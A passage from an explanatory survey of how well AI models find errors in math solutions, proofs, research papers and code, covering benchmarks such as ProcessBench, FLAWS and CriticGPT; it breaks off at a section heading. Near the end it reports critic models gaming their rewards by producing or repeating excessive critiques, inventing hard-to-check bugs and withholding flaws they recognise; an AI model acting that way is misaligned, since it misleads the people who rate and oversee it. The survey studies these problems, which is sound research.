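### Step-level tests in mathematics

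ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions that Zheng and colleagues had experts mark, uses the same format. An item might look like this.

*Pens come in packs of three for $2. Mia buys 12 pens and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?*

1. Twelve pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs.
2. Four packs cost 4 × $2 = $6.
3. $20 − $6 = $14.
4. Mia gets $14 in change.

The right reply is step 2, because only the first error counts. If the solution is sound, the right reply is −1.

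Researchers compute the share of sound solutions that the model marks as correct (*a*) and the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the step containing the first mistake (*b*). The F1 score combines them as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A model that marks every solution as correct has *a* = 100% and *b* = 0, so its F1 is 0.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the 400 easiest ProcessBench items, which are school-level word problems. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, read each solution as a whole, it passed 98% of the sound ones but located the error in only 46% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model, located 81% of the errors but passed only 79% of the sound solutions. With a method that checks each block of a solution against the blocks before it, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 95% of the sound solutions and still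 located 80% of the errors. Part of that improvement may be due to different instructions, since the whole-solution scores come from the test's public leaderboard.

If 50 of 1,000 solutions were faulty, DeepSeek-V3.2 would correctly locate about 40 errors whether it read each solution whole or checked it block by block. It would wrongly reject about 197 sound solutions when reading them whole and about 44 when checking block by block.

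PRMBench, another step-level test, covers a wider range of errors, including redundant steps, logically invalid steps, and a group made up of missing conditions, deceptive steps and problems with more than one solution. In the pens example, a redundant step might count the packs twice, and a problem with a missing condition might not give the price. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four models on 200 items of each kind. The table gives the percentage of items in which each model identified the first error.

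| Model | Redundant steps | Invalid steps | Missing conditions, deception, multiple solutions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 64 | 77 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57 | 75 | 50 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 | 71 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72 | 71 | 48 | 64 |

Every model found invalid steps at least 71% of the time, but none scored above 59% on the group with missing conditions. Unlike an invalid step, a missing condition isn't on the page, so a critic has to think of it. These models are small and cheap, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher.

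Ling and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each problem to see whether this would help them find the flawed step. It made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

They also report that o4-mini judged individual steps correctly 81% of the time, compared with 66% for identifying the first error. When most steps are correct, per-step accuracy overstates a model's ability to find errors, because the model gets credit for every correct step it doesn't flag.

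### Where an error starts and where it shows

A reader often notices an error some way after the author made it. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, use the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. With an extra step at the end, a faulty chain might run like this:

1. Hubble's launch was in 1992.
2. From 1992 to 2025 is 33 years.
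3. So Hubble had spent 33 years in orbit by 2025.
4. Astronauts first repaired it in December 1993, more than three years after its launch.

The launch was in 1990, so step 1 is false and step 4 is true. A critic that only compares each step with the ones before it will accept steps 2 and 3, which follow from step 1, but object to step 4, because December 1993 is less than two years after 1992. An author who trusts this critique may delete step 4 and keep the false date. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues' system looks up factual claims such as step 1 on the web and uses a logic program to check whether inferences such as step 2 follow from their premises.

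Wang and colleagues distinguish an error's origin, where it enters the reasoning, from its exposure, where it becomes visible. In their method, PRO, a model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can be built on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that stretch of reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again.

PRO then lists up to five steps where the error might have started. The model rewrites these steps one at a time, checking whether each change removes the inconsistency. It uses the results and the order of the steps to choose the most likely origin. In the Hubble chain, changing step 1 to 1990 and redoing the subtraction removes the conflict with step 4 without changing any true statement.

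The paper's example is a chain of medical reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with new diabetes. Step 2 settles on a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 describe the immune system plausibly, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd because beta cells make insulin and furosemide is a drug. The block-by-block method identified step 5 as the first mistake, while PRO correctly identified step 2. The example is imperfect because the furosemide error looks more like a separate mistake than a consequence of step 2.

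PRO's measured benefit depends on the material. On the school-level ProcessBench items, where errors probably show up soon after they occur, it located 0 to 6 percentage points more errors than the block-by-block method, depending on the model. On 450 medical chains, half of which contained a planted error, it located 8 to 15 points more errors but also passed 2 to 11 points fewer of the sound chains. Even with PRO, no model located more than 42% of the medical errors.

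### Proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to read the argument. A model can write proofs well and still be poor at judging them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading olympiad proofs.

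Barkallah and colleagues built a test from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research that no leading model could solve at the time. In its second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each of 39 solutions from four AI systems. Barkallah and colleagues removed one system's solutions, which were full of errors, and kept only the proofs that the referees agreed either needed major revision or were essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 known errors.

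To get credit, a verifier must quote the faulty passage and give the right reason it is wrong. In one proof, the error is an unsupported claim that a certain relation reverses direction. A verifier that quoted that claim but objected to its notation would get no credit. This standard is harder to meet than naming the faulty step, and closer to what an author needs from a critique.

The verifier was GPT-5.5 with web search, instructed to check every definition, check that each cited theorem's conditions held, and look for counterexamples. In a single reading it found about 13 of the 24 errors (54%), and 76% of its objections matched a known error.

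Barkallah and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 rewrite each proof as a set of small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model checked each module separately, assuming that the results the module relied on were true, and a final pass discarded objections that arose only from the rewriting. Recall rose to 66%, or about 16 errors, and precision was almost unchanged at 77%.

An olympiad solution shows why checking a proof in modules can work. An early result in the solution established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The two statements are easy to confuse in a long proof, but a verifier that is given both in one module can detect the difference.

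Repeated readings of the original proofs barely raised recall, so GPT-5.5 must have missed mostly the same errors each time. With the modules, recall rose to 71% over several readings.

The gain from restructuring is only about three errors, so it could easily change with another set of proofs. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into the answer key and judged whether its own objections matched it, which may have helped its score. Some of its supposed false alarms may point to real errors that the referees missed. With only three sound proofs, the test provides very little evidence about how often a verifier would reject a sound one.

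Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and inserted errors chosen to lower the grade by a certain number of points on the 0-to-7 marking scheme. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On this measure, a grade 4 points off counts 16 times as much as a grade 1 point off.

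Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76 and gave the same grade 58% of the time. The models all scored below 0.70, even with a correct solution and the marking scheme. When they had only the problem and the solution to grade, the best score fell to 0.53. This condition is more realistic because a critic usually has no correct solution to compare with.

Most of the models that Ospanov and colleagues examined in detail graded too generously. With the same standard instructions, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Because the solutions contained deliberate errors, high grades usually mean that the grader missed an error or thought it minor.

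A majority vote over 16 gradings agreed with the experts only about 5% better, in relative terms, than a single grading. The vote raised Kimi K2.5's score from 0.20 to 0.28, left Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.45 and lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.33 to 0.30. An ordinary user would probably see more instability than these small shifts suggest, because Ospanov and colleagues had reduced the models' randomness almost to zero. The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as repeating the grading. With a single grading, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored from 0.52 to 0.64 depending on which of three standard sets of instructions it used.

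Kimi K2.5 still gave 2.2 points too many after the vote. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, spending most of the effort on the most promising grades, and then judge which defence was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.63 and cut its excess to 0.3 points. The method may work because arguing for a low grade makes the model look for errors. But it needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it would not help with a new proof.

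Proofs can also fail by assuming something they should have shown. A small 2026 audit examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for questions from the first round of First Proof. All eight relied on at least one important claim that the model called a "standard argument" or a "fundamental result" without justifying it. Checking the references would not have caught these gaps, and the audit found no confirmed invented citations.

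A tool for finding such unstated premises raised five flags, all correct, and caught half of the flawed proofs. Five flags are too few to establish high precision, because a tool whose flags were right only 60% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in thirteen. Every proof had the flaw, so the audit could not measure how often the tool would flag a proof without it.

### Longer texts, looser rules and fewer faulty items

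Most of these solutions are short, and everything needed to check them is on the page or in common knowledge. Accuracy drops as solutions get longer, even when the rules stay simple. Wang and colleagues varied the length of an addition puzzle and inserted an error in half the solutions. With Llama 3.3, the accuracy of the block-by-block method fell from 99% on the shortest version to 47% on the longest, and that of PRO fell from 98% to 57%.

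Errors are even harder to find in whole papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. When it read each text eight times, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in competition-level proofs but roughly 60% of the errors in the papers. Length explains only part of this gap, because the papers also contain harder mathematics.

Each of these tests also depends on an agreed rule for what counts as a mistake. Such rules exist for sorting words and, to a lesser degree, for marking olympiad proofs, where experts with a marking scheme still gave different grades 42% of the time. The First Proof test avoided the problem by leaving out proofs on which the referees disagreed. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can apply a shared standard, but much weaker evidence of how well it finds flaws in texts whose readers dispute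 the standard.

Faulty items usually outnumber sound ones in these tests, which favours models that tend to report errors. The medical chains are an exception because half of them were sound, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected two-thirds of the sound ones when it read the chains whole.

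## Tests with errors planted in scientific papers

People could mark the first wrong step in the short solutions used in step-by-step tests. Marking the errors in a twenty-page research paper takes an expert in its subject, and experts often disagree about what is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the error themselves. They take a paper they presume to be sound, change it so that one of its main claims fails, and ask a model to find the change.

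### Thirteen short papers and GPT-4

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer science papers and put an error in each. They showed GPT-4 the format with an extra paper about searching a sorted list of *m* numbers. Its fictional author claims to have a method that needs √*m* comparisons and a proof that no method can do better. Binary search, which halves the list at each step, needs only about log₂ *m* comparisons. For a million numbers that is about 20 instead of 1,000, so the proof must be wrong.

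GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors, under generous scoring. Liu and Shah used three prompts, took three responses to each, and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it. GPT-4 found 5 errors with the plainest prompt, 6 with a prompt that included the binary search example, and 7 when given each paper a few sentences at a time. It also raised false alarms on two of the papers. Every paper contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often GPT-4 would report errors in sound papers. Eight other models of the time found none of the errors.

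None of the six papers in which GPT-4 missed the error contained a complete proof of the false claim. GPT-4 therefore could not find a faulty step, and would have needed to know already that the claim was false, as a reader of the search paper has to know about binary search.

In a pilot, Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 gave more useful responses when they asked it a specific question, such as whether the paper contained errors, than when they asked it to write a review. The pilot was very small, but a later experiment had a similar result. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Two open models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when Alharbi added a sentence telling them to verify the content. Giving the models the papers' figures along with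 the text lowered detection and raised the scores they awarded.

One likely reason is that a general review has to cover much besides correctness, and a model can fill it with easier remarks. Like *ReviewerGPT?*, another early test found GPT-4 unreliable. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes an experiment by Kadi and Aslaner with 15 short medical articles, in which GPT-4 struggled with major problems, such as a title that did not match the contents, and focused on typographical errors.

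### How FLAWS plants an error

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated the method to apply it to hundreds of full papers. They began with 623 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that had first appeared online after January 2025. Peer review made it less likely that the papers already contained serious errors, and the recent dates reduced the chance that the tested models had seen the originals in training.

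Either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 then planted the errors. The model read a paper and listed its main claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held, and explained the error. Its instructions were to make each error subtle, consistent with the surrounding text and detectable from the text alone.

One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to review each other's work. Reviewers bid on papers, and a program assigns papers using a score that combines the bid with *T*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a paper matches the reviewer's own writing. In the original, the score is half of *T*, and a bid doubles the score. Gemini replaced the doubling with a fixed bonus of 0.1. At a typical *T* of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. The paper's claim that colluders can obtain up to 30%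 of the papers they target therefore no longer follows from its method.

Xi and colleagues filtered out many of the errors because they were too easy or otherwise unsuitable. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the errors discarded those that only restated a limitation the paper already had, and then those it considered too easy. A program dropped errors it could not match to a passage in the original. Another fresh copy of the model then received the altered paper, with a warning that someone had broken one of its claims, and looked for the error. Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. They also dropped papers that would no longer convert to PDF, and kept one error for each remaining paper.

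| Errors left after each stage | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Check that the error is valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removal of errors the model considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Match with the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removal of errors the model can find itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| Conversion to PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One error per paper | 448 | 265 |

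The final set has 713 papers. GPT-5 rejected about four-fifths of its own valid errors as too easy, while Gemini rejected about a sixth of its own. People checked 59 of the remaining errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be genuine.

### What the FLAWS score counts

Each tested model read the PDF and returned up to ten passages that it suspected, with the most serious first. Xi and colleagues also capped the length of a passage, since a model could otherwise succeed by flagging the whole paper. A flagged passage is a hit if a model acting as judge says that it matches the answer key, or if its wording is close enough to a passage in the key. Closeness is

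similarity = 1 − *d*/*n*,

where *d* is the number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other, and *n* is the length of the longer passage. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. This scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

In the collusion paper, Grok 4 flagged seven passages. The sixth contained the altered formula, with a similarity of 0.62, so it counted as a hit in the top ten but not in the top three. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged four passages and missed the error.

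The score is a loose measure of whether a model locates the error. A model scores a hit by pointing to the right passage, even if its reason for suspecting the passage is wrong. The answer key also includes unaltered passages that depend on the error, such as the sentences in the collusion paper that report the 30% figure, so a model that doubted this headline result for an unrelated reason could score a hit.

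The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each model found. The last column shows roughly how many flagged passages a person would have to read for each planted error found, calculated by dividing the average number of flagged passages by the share of errors found.

| Model | Found in top 3 | Found in top 10 | Average passages flagged | Passages per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
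| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 19 |

GPT-5 found twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top ten, but it also flagged more than twice as many passages. The five models differ little on the measure in the last column. GPT-5's lead is smaller in the top three, but flagging more passages can't explain it there.

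The score doesn't count false alarms. GPT-5 flagged about 850 passages for every 100 papers and found the planted error in 39 of those papers. Some of the other passages may contain real flaws, since accepted papers have them too, but an expert would have to read each one to find out. FLAWS therefore can't show whether GPT-5's list would be useful to an author.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, made a rough estimate of precision using 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them after finding a specific error. OpenAI's o3 could report up to five problems per paper, and it identified that error in 48.2% of the papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself then judged whether each reported problem was real, and both accepted only about 30%. They had no answer key for this task, so they may have rejected valid reports or accepted bad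 ones.

*Beyond Sycophancy*, by Furtmann and Gerard, uses 20 excerpts from the methods sections of clinical research. Ten each contain one major flaw and the other ten are sound, so false alarms can be counted directly. It is much easier to be confident that a short excerpt is sound than that a whole paper is.

### Clinical trials and the models of 2026

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv that reported far higher detection rates for 15 models tested on reports of clinical trials. Two news reports describe the results: Gomenyuk's *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026, in Russian) and Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (in Polish).

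The test used two sets of manuscripts. The older set comes from a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers assessed three trial reports without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The newer set consists of reports of randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error planted. Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded each review against a fixed answer key without knowing which reviewer wrote it.

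The weakest model found 53% of the errors, GPT-6 Luna 86% and GPT-6.1 Sol 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, with 96% overall and up to 99% in the newer papers according to Geekweek Interia, while Gomenyuk gives 99% as its rate for serious errors. The human reviewers of 2008 found about 27%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

The 2008 study is published, so a model might have learned about its manuscripts and their errors in training. The newer set contains papers too recent for that. If Geekweek Interia's breakdown is right, Opus 5.5 did at least as well on those papers as on the old manuscripts, so memory of the manuscripts is unlikely to explain its score.

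Models may still do well on the newer set because they are familiar with the types of error. Medicine has well-known standards for what a trial report should contain, such as CONSORT, which dates from 1996 and was last updated in 2025. A model that works through such a list, checking how the researchers assigned patients or whether an ethics committee approved the trial, will find many common errors without having to work out what is unusual about the particular trial. This is useful, since trial reports often have these faults, but noticing that an altered formula undermines a paper's conclusion is a different skill.

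Detection rates also measure only recall, which a model could raise by questioning random assignment, ethical approval and the analysis of the treatment effect in every trial. Gomenyuk's account gives no false-alarm rate, so an editor can't judge from the 99% detection rate how likely a flagged error is to be real.

The 2008 reviewers did not know there were errors to find, so their 27% measures ordinary reviewing, not what an expert who suspected errors could do. It fits other evidence on ordinary reviewing. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment with nine significant errors planted in trial manuscripts. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. The best models lead by so much that human reviewers might well still trail them under better conditions, but the 2008 figure isn't enough to tell.

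### Why 39% and 99% need not conflict

GPT-5 scored 39% in FLAWS and Opus 5.5 scored 99% on clinical trials, but these results come from different models, errors, subjects and scoring rules. Several of the experiments changed one of these factors while keeping the material the same, and each change affected the score greatly.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
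| The model looking for errors | The clinical trial reports | from 53% to 96% |
| The model that planted the errors | DeepSeek as the critic, with FLAWS scoring | 39% or 28% |
| The judge deciding what counts as a hit | o3's reports on the withdrawn papers | 80% or 50% |

Newer models could account for much of the gap. GPT-5 was the best of the five models in FLAWS, but all five date from 2025, and in the clinical test some models' scores on the same papers differed by more than 40 points.

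The 39% is also a score on unusually hard errors, because FLAWS removes the errors that the planting model can find. In that filter, GPT-5 found 726 of the last 1,358 errors it had written, or 53%. It then found 31% of its surviving errors in the final test. These figures suggest that GPT-5 would find about two-thirds of its errors in at least one of two attempts, even without counting the 7,383 that it had already rejected as too easy. This estimate is rough because the filter used a different file format and a stricter scoring rule, and it revealed to GPT-5 that someone had broken a claim. The errors in the older clinical set date from 2008, and no model helped choose them.

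The third row concerns what counts as a hit. Zhang and Abernethy had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judge the same o3 reports. Gemini judged that o3 had found the author's error in 80.4% of the papers, while o3 put the figure at 50.2%. The 48.2% above counts only the papers where both judged that o3 had found the error. In one case, a report described a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the author's note described an error in equation 13. Gemini counted this as a match because it considered it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

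The judges in the clinical test had a fixed answer key, which should leave less room for such guesses. Both judges are Claude models, like the top scorer, and may prefer a style similar to their own even when the reviewer's name is hidden. Such a preference might matter for the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but hardly for the gap between 39% and 99%.

These experiments can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how familiar the errors are, because the two tests differ in both. FLAWS has errors tailored to particular machine-learning papers, while the clinical test has standard errors in medical papers. Researchers could separate the two effects by planting both kinds of error in the same set of trials. Running Opus 5.5 on FLAWS would show how much of the gap comes from newer models. Until someone does that, the 99% shouldn't be taken as the rate at which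 the best models find any serious error in any paper, or the 39% as current.

### Limits of planted errors

Planting an error changes the text of a paper but not the research behind it. The altered collusion paper states a wrong formula, yet its results still come from the original one. An author who had really used the weaker formula would have reported weaker results. A planted error can therefore leave a mismatch that a real error would not, and a careful critic may find the error that way. The paper also still attributes its formula to a 2016 conference, so a model that remembers the conference's actual formula could spot the change without thinking about collusion. Such traces matter just as much when developers train critics on planted bugs, because a critic may learn to look for signs of planting.

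Tests with planted errors also cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. FLAWS uses errors that a model could invent and then fail to find, which may differ from the errors people make. *SciReview*, a benchmark from 2026, instead uses human experts, who insert a few natural errors into research texts by other experts and record why each one is wrong. The rules exclude trivial mistakes that a reader could settle by looking something up. This method should produce more realistic errors, but it takes much more expert time per paper.

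Real flaws that nobody planted can also lower a critic's score. If a critic ranks three real weaknesses in an accepted paper above the planted error, FLAWS counts a miss in the top three. Using accepted papers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and better critics will probably run into it more often because they will find more of the real flaws. Scores on planted errors could therefore understate the ability of the strongest models. Checks of unaltered published papers avoid this problem.

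A model that found every planted error in a paper could still miss serious errors that don't appear in the text. Zhang and Abernethy excluded withdrawn papers whose problems a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or an error in a key source. Conversely, Gomenyuk notes that an error in an article does not prove that the study itself was flawed.

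## Models trained to write critiques, and whether they help human reviewers

In most of the tests so far, researchers told general-purpose models to look for errors. Developers also train models specifically to write critiques, largely to help train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains it to write replies that get high ratings. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, the chatbot may learn to make them. A critic that points out these errors could make the ratings more accurate, as long as the raters can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

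### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to critique summaries that each cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story about a king called Steve, and the summary gives it as a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

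Saunders and colleagues trained one model to imitate all the tasks their hired workers did. The workers wrote more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 texts, along with summaries that answered them. They also marked whether model-written summaries had flaws, wrote critiques of them, judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and wrote improved summaries. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, so the model was unlikely to write a critique that no worker would have written.

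Workers then looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some workers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These workers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Among summaries written by the model itself, unassisted workers criticized 54% and assisted workers 78%. Most of the additional critiques were about minor flaws, usually something the summary left out.

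Saunders and colleagues tested whether assisted workers were finding more real flaws or only raising more bad objections. They had workers write some summaries that were misleading on purpose and record the flaw they had hidden. Assisted workers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time and unassisted workers 27%. The writers of these summaries also judged the other workers' critiques, and considered 71% of the assisted ones valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

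Workers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so the task was fairly easy. They also came from the same pool as the people whose critiques the model had learned to imitate. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

### Recognizing a flaw and putting it into words

A model may recognize that a text is bad but be unable to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between these abilities by having a model write two answers to the same question and then choosing between them in two ways.

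In one version, the model estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower probability. In the other, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder criticism. If *D* is the average quality of the answers chosen by the model's estimates, and *C* is the average quality of those chosen by its critiques, then

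gap = *D* − *C*.

A positive gap means that the model's critiques leave out some of its information about which answer is worse. One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats an unselected answer from the same model. A random choice between two answers wins 50% of the time, and a perfect choice at most 75%. If choosing by the estimates won 62% of the time and choosing by the critiques won 57%, the gap would be 5 points.

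The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Among four artificial tasks that a program could mark, it was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models close the gap.

The gap can be positive or negative for reasons other than unspoken knowledge. Because a person checks the critiques before they count, a model can do well by offering objections it has little confidence in, which lowers the gap. With summaries, a model might recognize a careless worker's writing style and guess that the summary has a flaw without knowing what the flaw is, which raises the gap.

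OpenAI researchers looked for the gap again two years later, in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to say only whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can therefore find bugs that a yes-or-no model misses, so the gap is only a rough measure of what a model notices but doesn't say.

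### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to review short pieces of code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written in reply to users.

Training began with contractors editing code written by ChatGPT to plant subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were asked to make sure it missed the bug at least once, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

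The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

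Planting bugs in the code gave raters something definite to check. When code had no planted bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues also trained a critic only on code without planted bugs, and it did much worse, probably because the reward model had learned from inconsistent ratings.

The last step takes place when the critic writes. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, a program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, so that it has to comment on something. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model rates highest, and forces the critic to quote another passage. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

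*r* + *λn*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a number that the developers choose. A larger *λ* gives longer and more complete critiques with more spurious points. The four settings that McAleese and colleagues tried gave between two and five comments on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT made four.

One sample critique from CriticGPT contains both a real flaw and a more doubtful complaint. A user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2". It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, saying this "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions".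 McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated the severity of points like the second.

### The critic alone, the person alone and the two together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques on planted bugs, which resembled the training data, and on naturally occurring bugs, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a rater had already noticed and described. Contractors judged the critiques without knowing who had written them. On planted bugs, they preferred a model's critique to a person's more than 80% of the time. The table gives the results for naturally occurring bugs.

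| Critique written by | Completeness | Nitpicks and invented bugs | Preferred to a person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | lowest | fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | much higher | most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | about the same as CriticGPT alone | in between | 60.4% |

Reviewers using CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and rarely added any, so they were useful mainly as a filter. Together, a reviewer and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone would have made at the same level of completeness.

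The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They were a fair sample of the people OpenAI paid for this work, but McAleese and colleagues think that better reviewers than the models surely exist. The researchers attribute most of the difference between the critics and the models to three causes, in order of importance: the human critics wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were hard to spot. Someone had already caught the natural bugs, so the comparison doesn't cover mistakes that raters usually miss.

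To look for missed mistakes, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the reply with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer lowered the rating substantially because of the critique, and this process uncovered hundreds of errors. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" replies without a critique lowered the rating that far only 6% of the time.

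Better detection may not be the only reason for the difference between 24% and 6%. The 24% covers only replies the critic had objected to, which probably had more errors to begin with. The reviewers had also just read an argument that the reply was bad, and some may have accepted a wrong argument. Three-quarters of the critic's objections did not lead to a much lower rating. Serious errors were rare in this data, and when flaws are rare, a larger share of objections are false alarms. Some of these objections may still have identified small but real flaws.

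### Why ratings may reward a damning tone

A rater who can't check an objection has to judge it by how it reads. An invented security hole sounds more important than a correct remark about a small inefficiency and may take an hour to disprove. If raters give high marks to objections they can't refute, training will favour critics that make serious, hard-to-check claims. The training data can add to this incentive. Most of the code in CriticGPT's training had a planted bug, so a critic that reported nothing would nearly always have missed something.

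CriticGPT exaggerated, as the file example shows, and McAleese and colleagues call its rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "still quite high". But reinforcement learning seems to have made the critic more cautious. On naturally occurring bugs, the version without the search step made far fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT, but it also missed more real problems. The raters had a description of the bug and instructions to mark down nitpicks, which probably explains much of this caution. People rating critiques of an ordinary essay would not have such a description.

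Experiments with automatic rewards show more clearly how a critic can raise its score without becoming more useful. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a critic for covering the points that human critics had made. The critic learned to write too many critiques, and its performance on separate tests fell while its reward rose. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for precision. After longer training, the critic began repeating the same critique many times, which again raised its reward.

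A true objection may also be hard to convey. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic was rewarded for persuading a judge model to reach the correct verdict on a solution, and its reward rose only slowly.

None of these results directly measures whether training on human ratings makes a critic sound more severe. A direct test would compare how serious the critic's objections sound with how serious the bugs are, before and after training.

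### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct fix

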